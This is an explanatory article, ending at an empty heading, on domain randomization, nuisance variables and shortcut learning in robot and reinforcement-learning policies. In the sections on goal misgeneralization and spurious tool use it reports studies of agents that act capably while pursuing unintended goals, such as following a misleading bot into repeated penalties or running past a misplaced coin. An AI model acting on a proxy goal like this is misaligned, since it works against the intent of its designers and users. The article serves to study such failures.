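# Domain randomization and unknown nuisance variables in training environments

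## Incidental features and why agents come to rely on them

Domain randomization trains machine-learning models, most often ones that control robots, in a simulated world whose incidental features keep changing. Designers pick features that should make no difference to the task, such as wall colour or floor friction, and draw new values for them at random throughout training. When wall colour varies this way, responding to it does little to improve the model's performance. Designers can randomize only the features they have thought of, and a simulated world has many more.

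Many of these models learn by reinforcement learning. An agent (the program that controls the robot, or a character in a game) repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action, and along the way it receives numerical rewards. The agent's rule for turning what it has observed into actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as the agent's goal. Designers write the reward but not the policy, and they usually cannot tell from the policy what the agent is responding to.

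Suppose a company wants a household robot that carries dirty cups to the sink. It builds several thousand simulated kitchens and gives the agent one point for every cup that ends up in the sink. The kitchens differ in size and wall colour, but they all come from one template that puts the sink under a window, as in many real kitchens. The robot learns quickly. But in a customer's flat, where the sink is on an inside wall and the window is above a desk, it carries the cups to the desk without spilling them.

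The training distribution consists of the simulated kitchens, each weighted by how often it comes up, and the deployment distribution consists of the customers' homes. The support of the training distribution is the set of all kitchens the template can produce, and the customer's flat lies outside it. Some mismatch like this is normal. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that autonomous robots inevitably meet situations that nobody can specify exhaustively in advance.

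In this example the sink is the goal cue, the feature that the designers intend the agent to act on. The window is a nuisance variable. It should not affect where the cups go, but it predicted where the reward was during training. The term comes from statistics. NIST's handbook page *Randomized block designs* defines nuisance factors as those that may affect a measured result but are not of primary interest, such as the room temperature during an experiment. In machine learning, nuisance variables cause trouble when their link to the right answer changes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, 2021) gives the example of animal photographs, where the background predicts the animal until someone photographs the same animal elsewhere. A nuisance variable is called a spurious cue, or shortcut, when a model comes to rely on it because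 it predicted the right answer in training.

The designers' intent, not anything in the kitchens, makes the sink the goal and the window the nuisance. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with birds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water, and a model that learns to distinguish them from landbirds often relies on the background. That is a shortcut if the designers want the model to classify by the bird's own characteristics. If they wanted it to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one, even though the images and labels would be the same.

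### Losing the skill and losing the goal

A cup left on the desk is a different kind of failure from a cup dropped on the floor. If the flat had polished tiles, which no training kitchen had, the robot's wheels might slip until it tipped over. That would be a failure of capability, because a skill that worked in training would have stopped working. In the desk case, the robot still steers, grips and avoids the furniture, but it pursues the wrong goal. This is goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new setting but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. The paper's best-known example is a game character trained in levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the character runs past it.

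*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and must visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the agent's view was turned upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When the expert was replaced by a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle just as skilfully and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the reward. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent usually gets by standing still or moving at random.

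The reward was correct throughout, as it was in the kitchen example. This separates goal misgeneralization from the more familiar problem of a badly written reward, where the agent does what it is rewarded for but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. When Shah and colleagues say that an agent has a goal, they mean only that an observer can describe its behaviour as performing some task well. They do not assume that the network represents the goal internally.

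### What reward leaves open

The robot can end up following the window even though the company rewarded it only for putting cups in the sink. Training raises a policy's expected reward, averaged over the training distribution of kitchens. A policy that carries cups to the sink and one that carries them to whatever stands under the window make the same movements in every kitchen the template can produce, because the sink is always under the window. The two policies therefore earn the same average reward, however many kitchens the company builds and however long it trains the robot. A more carefully written reward would not help either, because both policies would earn it.

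*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls such an environment "non-distinguishing", meaning that every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training there therefore never gives a signal against pursuing the wrong goal. A few exceptions may not change this. If one kitchen in a thousand has its window away from the sink, the window policy loses only about a thousandth of the available reward, and a training run that stops slightly short of the best possible score can still end with that policy.

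When several policies earn the same reward, something else determines which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues suggest two possibilities: chance, for example in the network's starting values, and inductive bias, meaning the tendency of a given architecture and training algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had not determined whether the agent should follow colour or shape, and it went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger experiment with 108 agents and 276 pairings of objects, most of them new to the agent, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. A simple ranking of the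 objects predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, although the training objective did not require such consistency. Agents therefore do develop something like stable preferences, but colour mattered more in one of these rather similar maze experiments and shape in the other, so it is unwise to assume beforehand which feature an agent will follow.

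Real robots show the same pattern. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, worked with π0, a general-purpose policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction. They gave it further training on real-world demonstrations in which one camera position always went with one instruction and a second position with another. When they then gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction. It had learned from demonstrations and not from reward, but the gap in the evidence is the same. Xing and colleagues express it with two sets of factors, *u* for those that matter to the task and *v* for those that do not. Shortcuts arise when the two are not independent in the training data, that is, when

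*p*<sub>train</sub>(*u*, *v*) ≠ *p*<sub>train</sub>(*u*) · *p*<sub>train</sub>(*v*).

In words, knowing where the camera stands tells the model something about what it has to do.

More data does not by itself remove the dependence. Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot demonstrations, holds more than a million episodes, yet Xing and colleagues found that three policies trained on it would pick up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task came from one part of the collection and the Coke can from another. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) write in *When Listening Becomes Easier* that more data reduces the problem only when it adds the relevant variation. They also found that the model matters. On one small dataset with a planted link between viewpoint and task, some models relied heavily on the viewpoint, while SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, did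 not rely on it at all.

An agent can also learn a shortcut that is hard to detect from its score. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, which call for a web search, and on mathematics problems, which call for a Python interpreter. They attached a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label to all the factual questions. After training, they put the tag on school mathematics problems. The agents searched the web on 40.1% of these problems with the tag and 0.9% without it, yet accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. No comparable habit formed when the mathematics problems carried code-like tags during training instead, and Yang and colleagues connect this with the agents having barely improved at mathematics. If this pattern holds generally, agents become more prone to shortcuts as they become more capable,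 but one task learned and one not learned is little evidence for a general rule.

### Simulation and the features it holds constant

Robots train in simulation because hardware is expensive and needs people to look after it, and an untrained policy can break it. A modern simulator can also run thousands of copies of a robot at once. But the simulated environment differs from the real one, and roboticists call this difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) breaks it down into many smaller gaps. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid and its motors as responding instantly. They rarely model joint wear or the battery, whose voltage drops under load. A policy can score well by exploiting these inaccuracies, which are present in every training episode. Sim-to-real transfer, the step of running the trained policy on a physical machine,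 then fails because the inaccuracies are no longer there.

Engineers can and do respond by making the simulator more accurate. Domain randomization instead leaves the inaccuracies in place and varies the simulator. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave an early statement of the idea in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*: with enough variability in simulation, the real world may appear to the model as just another variation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as a training distribution broad enough that the real world falls within its support. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides the features usually varied into visual ones (lighting, textures, backgrounds) and physical ones (mass, joint friction, contact forces).

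Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, they randomized the number and shape of the distracting objects, the positions and textures of everything on the table, the position and angle of the camera, the lights, and the noise in the image. These are all listed features, meaning features that the designers vary. Although the training data included no real images of the task, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average.

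Tobin and colleagues deliberately held the height of the table constant, because they had only one uncalibrated camera and a fixed height simplified the task to two dimensions. Table height was therefore a known feature, though unlisted. Anyone who moves the system to a taller table knows what to check, and a designer who wants to cover taller tables can add height to the list.

Other unlisted features have gone unnoticed. The window over the sink would be an example if whoever drew the template never thought of it as a choice. Many such features are harmless. A feature causes trouble only if it predicts reward in training but not in deployment, and the learner has come to rely on it. Designers cannot vary a feature they have not identified, or test whether it meets these conditions. Gerigk and colleagues detect a shortcut by training on task A with cue A and task B with cue B, then testing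 task A with cue B and task B with cue A. Yang and colleagues compare each question with and without its tag. Both tests require knowing what the cue is, and in both studies the researchers had planted the cue themselves or knew exactly where it was.

Randomizing more parameters does not necessarily cover the unknown features. The survey *World Models* (2026) observes that randomization changes the parameters of a physics engine but not the engine itself. An agent may therefore train on a thousand friction coefficients but only one formula for friction. Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for sim-to-real transfer begins with a simulation that represents all the variables relevant to the application, which assumes that someone can list them. Statistical methods have a similar requirement. According to *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), robustness to spurious correlations requires knowledge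 beyond the training examples, such as labels that record the nuisance in each one.

Laboratory scientists also use randomization to deal with unknown nuisances. The rule in the NIST handbook is "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot", which means holding the most important nuisance factors constant within each group of trials and relying on randomization for the rest. The experimenter assigns the treatment at random, which on average breaks its link with every other factor, including those nobody has thought of. Domain randomization usually randomizes the nuisance features themselves, one by one, so any feature the designer leaves out can keep whatever link it had to the reward.

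## How randomizing a feature stops it from predicting reward

To randomize a feature, designers make it a parameter of the simulator, which is a setting that the training program can change between episodes. Call the full set of parameters ξ. It might include the wall colour, the floor friction and the weight of a cup. The designers choose a distribution *p*(ξ), and at the start of each episode the program draws new values from it, builds the corresponding world and lets the agent act there. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) writes the aim of training as

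max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>ξ ∼ *p*(ξ)</sub> [ *J*(π; ξ) ],

where *J*(π; ξ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in a world with parameters ξ. By changing *p*(ξ), designers can change which policy comes out best on average, even if they leave the reward alone.

Suppose the reward lies on the left or the right side of a room, equally often. In the original simulator the wall is blue whenever the reward is on the left and green whenever it is on the right. The designers now flip a coin for the colour in each episode, separately from whatever places the reward. This makes the two independent:

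*p*(left | blue) = *p*(left | green) = *p*(left) = 1/2.

An agent that goes left in blue rooms now finds the reward half the time, which is no better than guessing. Training therefore no longer favours responding to the colour.

A feature can vary widely without being independent of the reward. For example, rooms with the reward on the left could come in a thousand shades of blue, and the others in a thousand shades of green. The colour would vary a lot but still perfectly predict whether the reward is on the left.

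A small number of independent draws can still produce a link by chance. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied this problem in wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. Each camera's background stays the same, so with few cameras, some background detail, such as the number of trees, will happen to correlate with certain species. Taking more photographs with the same cameras does not remove the correlation. Gao and colleagues analysed a simple linear model with *D* training cameras and backgrounds that can differ in *p* ways. When *D* is smaller than *p*, their lower bound on the extra error at new cameras is proportional to 1 − *D*/*p*. With 50 cameras and 500 ways of differing, this factor is 0.9. A simulator has an advantage because it can draw a new background for every episode.

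### Randomization as an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, explain the effect causally. The country where an animal photograph was taken influences both the animal and the landscape in it. A photograph from Switzerland is more likely to show a cow than a camel, and a green pasture than a desert. The country is a confounder, a common cause that makes the animal and the landscape correlated although neither causes the other.

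If somebody chose the landscape at random, the country would no longer influence it, and the landscape would carry no information about the animal. In the notation of causal inference,

*p*(animal | do(landscape)) = *p*(animal),

where "do" means that someone has set the landscape and not merely observed it. With real animals, this would mean moving cows to deserts. Ilse and colleagues approximate the intervention by randomly altering existing pictures, for example their colours. In a simulator, designers can carry out the intervention itself. The template for the kitchens with a window over every sink is a common cause of both positions. Once the program draws the window's position separately, the template no longer links the two.

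People who have only a fixed dataset can sometimes reweight it. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) describes a method that gives rare combinations of nuisance and label more weight until the two are independent in the weighted data. But the method needs at least a few examples of each rare combination, such as cows in deserts, so it couldn't help with the simulated kitchens, none of which had a window away from the sink.

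Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, apply the causal reading to robots. They show that an intervention is safe if it leaves the rewards and the effects of actions unchanged. If the task is to reach the red target, repainting the table is safe but repainting the target is not. They also adapt a theorem from causal inference to show that if the reward depends linearly on the variables that describe the world, with Gaussian noise, then intervening on every one of those variables is enough to identify which of them cause the reward. Designers cannot do this when some features are unidentified. Ilse and colleagues similarly warn that in real applications, designers usually cannot check whether they have altered all the features that the setting influences, or whether they have also altered some that belong to the right answer.

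The test also distinguishes wall colour from friction, although engineers randomize both. The policy should learn to ignore only features like wall colour. It has to account for friction, because friction changes what the robot's actions do. Randomizing friction pushes the policy towards movements that work on most floors or, if the policy has a memory, towards working out how slippery the floor is and adapting.

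Making the colour independent of reward removes the incentive to use it, but the network may still respond to it. Mozifian and colleagues therefore added a training objective that makes the network's internal representations more similar for scenes that look different but lead to the same rewards. On a real robot arm, two versions of their method reached the target in 8 and 7 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 for a baseline with the same kinds of variation but without this objective. Ten trials per method are too few to rule out chance, though the method also did better on most of the simulated tasks.

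### How often the colour has to be random

Designers may also weaken the link between colour and reward without removing it. Whether this is enough depends on how well the agent can perceive the goal cue.

Suppose a small flag marks the side with the reward, and the agent reads the flag correctly with probability *r*. The wall colour always matches the reward side, except in a fraction *q* of levels where a coin flip sets it. Half of those flips match by luck, so the colour matches in 1 − *q*/2 of all levels. When the flag and the colour point to the same side, the agent has nothing to decide. When they conflict, exactly one of them is right. If the two err independently, the probabilities are:

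- flag right and colour wrong: *r* · *q*/2
- flag wrong and colour right: (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*/2)

An ideal learner, meaning one that earns as much reward in training as possible, follows the flag in conflicts only if the first probability is larger. Multiplying out the second gives 1 − *r* − *q*/2 + *rq*/2. The term *rq*/2 then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*q* > 2(1 − *r*).

The colour has to be random in more than 20% of levels if the agent reads the flag correctly 90% of the time, but only in more than 2% if it reads the flag correctly 99% of the time. The table shows *r* = 0.9, with a deployment setting where colour and reward side are unrelated.

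| Levels with random colour (*q*) | Colour matches reward side | Ideal learner follows | Success in training | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | colour | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | colour | 95% | 50% |
| 30% | 85% | flag | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | flag | 90% | 90% |

Raising *q* from 0 to 10% does not improve performance in deployment, but somewhere between 10% and 30% the ideal learner switches abruptly from one cue to the other. Training success falls as *q* rises, so a designer who judged the four versions by their training scores would choose the one that performs worst in deployment.

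Designers can also raise *r*. Using a better camera or a larger flag to raise it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the randomization needed to a tenth. Heavy visual randomization can lower *r* if it makes the flag harder to see. Real networks are not ideal learners, so their thresholds may differ. If some other unvaried feature also matches the reward side, the learner can use that feature instead.

### Covering the deployment setting

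Domain randomization has a second condition besides independence: the support of the training distribution has to include the deployment setting. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, write this as

*P*<sub>DR</sub>(φ<sub>real</sub>) > 0,

where φ<sub>real</sub> stands for the parameters of the real world and *P*<sub>DR</sub> for the distribution that the designers draw from. For a continuous parameter such as friction, the chance of drawing any exact value is zero. Leibovich and colleagues therefore ask for a region around the real value within which no policy's performance changes much, and the training distribution has to give that region a positive probability.

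Either condition can hold without the other. In the second row of the table, every combination of colour and reward side occurs in training, so the deployment levels lie within the support. The ideal learner still follows the colour, because colour and reward side are not independent. If the walls were instead painted in randomly chosen shades of grey, their colour would be independent of the reward, but a room with bright red walls would lie outside the support.

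OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes some likely failures of the second kind. The researchers trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target orientations. They also tried a sphere, but the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. One explanation they offer is that they had not randomized any of the simulator's parameters for rolling. Some trials with other objects ended because an edge caught in one of the hand's screw holes, which the simulated hand lacked.

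Wider ranges do not help if the simulator has no parameter for how it differs from the real robot. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show that, for walking robots, any change in the simulator's parameters has the same effect as some extra torque at the joints, which may depend on how the robot is moving. A policy therefore transfers only if parameter changes can produce the torque pattern that matches the real discrepancy. A simulator with a simplified motor model cannot produce some of the patterns that real motors and gears cause, whatever parameter values the designers draw.

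The same reasoning about support now appears in work on language models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains agents that call software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text, mismatched motors with temporary tool errors, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools.

### Unrealistic textures and real objects

The wall colours in the example would be just as independent of the reward if nobody painted walls those colours in real life. Mozifian and colleagues conclude that variation does not have to be realistic, as long as it affects aspects of the scene that also vary in the real world. They extend this to extreme friction values, but their experiments varied only appearance, and changing friction alters the effects of actions, which their own test rules out.

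If a policy's actions don't depend on texture, it performs about equally well across a very wide range of textures, including many it has never seen. Training on unrealistic textures could therefore work even though it seems to conflict with the support condition. For example, if every simulated table has a random checker pattern, the training set contains no wooden tables, but a policy that has learned to disregard texture should still handle one. Whether random patterns are enough to teach a policy this is an empirical question.

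Tobin and colleagues tested this in 2017. They gave the surfaces in their simulated images a single random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern. The objects the network had to locate also had random textures, so it could not learn their colours and had to rely on size and shape. The researchers then tested the network on 480 real photographs of eight geometric objects, taken from 70 to 105 cm away. When the object was alone on the table, the average error ranged from 0.7 cm for a hexagonal prism to 1.3 cm for a cube. The largest average error was 3.2 cm, for a partly hidden tetrahedron. The error on simulated training images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the gap between simulation and reality had narrowed but not closed.

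They also retrained the network with parts of the procedure left out. The table gives the average errors on real photographs, in centimetres.

| Training procedure | Object alone | With distracting objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distracting objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

When trained without distracting objects, the network did almost as well as before on a bare table, but its error on a cluttered one was four times as large. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures, as one would expect if a small number of draws leaves accidental links. With 1,000 sets of textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. When there were enough simulated images, the network did not first need training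 on real photographs from a general collection, though the researchers had expected that it would.

They tested two of their most accurate networks by having a robot pick up the located object in increasingly cluttered scenes. The robot succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts. Another network, trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, let the robot pick up the can in 9 of 10 attempts among groceries that had not appeared in training.

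Later experiments confirm that visual randomization can greatly improve performance, but the features that matter most differ between studies. *VLK* (2026) tested a walking humanoid in simulation under changing light and camera conditions. The robot succeeded 41% of the time without visual randomization, 48% with only the camera randomized, 87% with only the lighting randomized and 90% with both. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which tested policies that follow written instructions, found the largest gains from varying the camera position and the height of the table, which Tobin and colleagues had held constant. Lighting and background brought only modest gains on their own. The results depend on the task and on what varies in the test, so a ranking of features from one robot may not apply to another.

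Tobin and colleagues showed only that a network can do without realistic textures on one task, and realism can still help. *RoboRender* (2026) uses a video generator to make simulated scenes photorealistic while keeping their geometry. The paper argues that standard randomization produces incoherent images that do not match real materials and light, and reports that policies trained on its images transfer directly to real robots on several tasks, including opening drawers and a fridge. But realism is not always best. *Physical AI* describes experiments that mixed simulated and real training data, in which the best policies could distinguish simulated from real data and a modest visual difference between the two helped.

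### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked how much reward a policy can lose when it moves from a randomized simulator to the real world without further training. They treat the simulator as a set of *M* environments that share states, actions and rewards but differ in how likely each action is to lead to each next state, for example because friction differs. Each training episode uses one environment, drawn with equal probability, and the agent is not told which. Its policy can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

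Chen and colleagues make two strong assumptions. One of the *M* environments is exactly the real world, and training finds the policy with the highest possible average reward. They then define the sim-to-real gap as

Gap(π) = *V*\*<sub>real</sub> − *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>real</sub>,

the reward that the best policy for the real world would earn there, minus the reward that the trained policy earns. In an episode of *H* steps with at most one point per step, the gap cannot exceed *H*.

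Their core argument starts with a policy that loses at most *C* in each of the *M* environments, compared with the best policy for that environment. The trained policy has an average reward at least as high, so its losses across all the environments add up to at most *MC*. None of these losses can be negative, since no policy beats the best one, so the gap is at most *MC* even if the entire loss falls on the real world. They then need to construct a policy with a small *C*. One way is to have the policy spend the first part of the episode identifying the environment and then act accordingly.

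For this to work, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues assume that it can do so within *D* steps on average. Otherwise an early mistake may be permanent, as when a robot breaks the only cup, and the gap can grow in proportion to *H*. If every pair of environments also differs noticeably somewhere, the gap grows only with powers of log *H*. If some are nearly alike, the bound is, up to a constant factor,

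Gap ≤ *D* √(*M*³ *H* log(*MH*)).

Ignoring the logarithm, making an episode 100 times longer raises the bound on total loss by a factor of 10, so the bound on loss per step falls to a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy loses at least on the order of √(*DMH*) in some set of environments, so the bound's growth with *H* is close to the best possible.

The bound scales much less favourably with *M*. With a thousand environments, *M*³ is a billion, so even if *D* and the constant factor are both 1, the bound is lower than the trivial limit *H* only for episodes of more than a billion steps. The theorem explains how the gap scales but does not predict its size for an actual robot.

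Real parameters usually vary continuously, which makes the number of possible environments infinite. For this case, Chen and colleagues require the trained policy's performance to change only gradually as the environment moves away from the real one. The main term of their bound is then divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. Including the real environment in the training distribution is therefore not enough if training rarely samples environments close to it. Widening a parameter's range makes it more likely to include the real value, but also makes environments close to that value rarer.

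In this theory, a policy can identify its environment only if it remembers what its earlier actions did. The results in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* fit this theory. Over ten trials each, a policy with memory achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row on the real robot hand, compared with 3 or 3.5 for policies without memory. After the policy with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory were enough to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

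Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) improve on parts of this in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. They attribute the heavy dependence on *M* partly to uniform randomization ignoring data from the real system. They analyse a method that first fits the randomization distribution to such data, and prove that under certain conditions the distribution narrows to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The method suits a quantity with one true value, such as the mass of a particular robot arm, better than it suits wall colour, which varies between customers' homes.

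According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap all assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robots' motor commands vary continuously. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for continuous commands, but only when the system is linear and the cost quadratic. In this setting, domain randomization with a well-chosen distribution approaches the best possible cost as fast as any method can when the data grow, but a method that guards against the worst case does better with little data.

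Chen and colleagues and Fickinger and colleagues both assume that the real world is one of the environments the simulator can represent. For the household robot, the simulator would have to be able to put the window somewhere other than over the sink. Their guarantees do not cover a home that differs from every simulated kitchen in a feature nobody listed.

### What randomization costs

Randomization makes training take longer. Learning to rotate the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (roughly 1.5 hours of computing time) without randomization and about 100 years (roughly 50 hours) with all of it. Most of the additional training was spent learning to handle different physics. On the real hand, the policy trained with every randomization achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 2 when only the physical randomizations were left out and 0 with no randomization.

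A policy that has to work under very different conditions may also become too cautious. If the floor could be icy, short slow steps are safest, and the robot may take them on dry floors too. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this reduces precision in tasks that need fast, accurate movement. Cha and colleagues trained a walking robot with three sets of randomization ranges and compared its forward speed with the commanded speed. The typical error was 0.27 m/s with wide ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.35 m/s with narrow ones, so too little randomization was more harmful here than too much. Sideways movement and turning hardly differed between the three.

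*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important physical quantities first, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. It also recommends including plausible dependencies between parameters, such as a heavier cup usually being harder to rotate. These dependencies don't weaken the independence argument, which requires only that the nuisance parameters be unrelated to where the reward is. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, found that drawing all values equally often can produce poor and inconsistent policies, and that training more often on the most informative variations helps. Other methods choose the ranges automatically, for example by widening them as the policy improves.

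Randomization can also destroy useful information. The networks of Tobin and colleagues could not use an object's colour to find it, even where colour would have been reliable. Gao and colleagues examined this loss of information in the wildlife photographs. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal depends on where the camera happens to be, but the background also shows the habitat, which can rule out some species. An animal in a Guatemalan forest, for example, is not an elephant. When an animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be needed to identify it.

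They compared two ways of randomizing the background. The first pasted the animal onto a background from any training camera. The second, which they call targeted augmentation, used only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species, which varies the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. They ran the same comparison on recordings of bird calls, where the targeted version mixed each call only with background sound from the same region. The table gives scores out of 100 on new cameras and microphones, with all species weighted equally.

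| Randomization of the background | Wildlife photographs | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Only backgrounds that fit the species or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

In the paper's linear model, randomizing everything about the background leaves an extra error that does not shrink as the training data include more cameras, because the model can no longer use the habitat. With targeted augmentation, the extra error approaches zero as the number of cameras grows. The theory also implies that randomizing everything can be worse than randomizing nothing, but on the real data even randomizing everything was a clear improvement. A designer may therefore gain by randomizing a feature even when unsure whether it carries useful information.

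Targeted augmentation requires someone to know which part of a feature is useful. Gao and colleagues, working with tissue slides from different hospitals, knew that stain colour varied with the laboratory's technique, while cell shapes helped to reveal tumours. They randomized only the stain colour and reached 90.5% accuracy at new hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative they tested. Some features are harder to divide into useful and irrelevant parts. *Meta Learning not to Learn* gives the example of a patient's age, which is often a nuisance in medical prediction but can also affect the course of a disease. Reweighting the data to make age and outcome independent is not enough, because the model can infer age from the other information and still use it.

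## How much variation changes the goal an agent learns

The ideal learner in the previous section switches from the wall colour to the flag at a definite point, but trained agents are less predictable. In several experiments, researchers have gradually weakened a known correlation to see when the agent's goal changes.

### A coin that is sometimes elsewhere

CoinRun, where agents ran past the misplaced coin, is a simple platform game. The character starts at the left of a level, jumps past obstacles and enemies, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot.

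An agent that ignores coins still bumps into some of them, so its raw score is weak evidence of its goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents collected it more often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had at least some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost the same scores whether or not the agent could see the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their trained agent with a program that only moves and jumps to the right. The program collected the coin in 55.50% of levels and the agent in 59.13%. They think the agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% could easily be mistaken for the score of an agent that tries to get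 the coin but often fails.

The baseline also makes up for a missing definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues count behavior as goal misgeneralization only if the agent receives low reward, but never formally define "low".

A program generated every level these agents trained on, each with its own layout, obstacles and enemies, so that they could not succeed by memorizing a few levels. This variety made them good at crossing unfamiliar levels, but it gave them no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level, since the two were always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires this kind of variety. Without it, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves and fail in new levels.

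The researchers then placed the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin in the test. Randomizing a larger share of levels reduced it further.

Moving the coin to random places broke its link to both the end wall and the rightward direction. The training algorithm has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. To find out whether the actor was also heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to associate the wall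 with reward. Varying only the wall's appearance would therefore have left the actor's habit intact. By randomizing the position of the goal cue, designers can disrupt positional cues that they have not identified, but cues that move with the coin, such as its colour, stay tied to the reward.

### Cheese near the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze, where a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner in every level, rather than varying its position in only a few levels, and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, the mouse got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location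 until the region was quite large.

This is surprising if one simply counts the levels that contradict the rule "go to the corner". In a four-by-four region where every square is equally likely, the cheese is away from the exact corner in 15 out of 16 levels, far more than 2%. But a slightly different rule, "go to the corner region, then look around for cheese", still works in all these levels. Training doesn't penalize this rule because the cheese is never far away.

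A threshold for the share of randomized levels, such as *q* > 2(1 − *r*), accounts only for how often the correlation fails, which the CoinRun experiment varied. It does not account for how far the correlation fails, which the maze experiment varied.

A narrow range is sometimes enough, however. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a version of CoinRun that placed the coin only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. One possible reason is that a character running from left to right comes close to every coin, while a mouse heading for a corner may never pass the cheese. The two teams also used different training algorithms, and only Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

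### Shields after the monsters have gone

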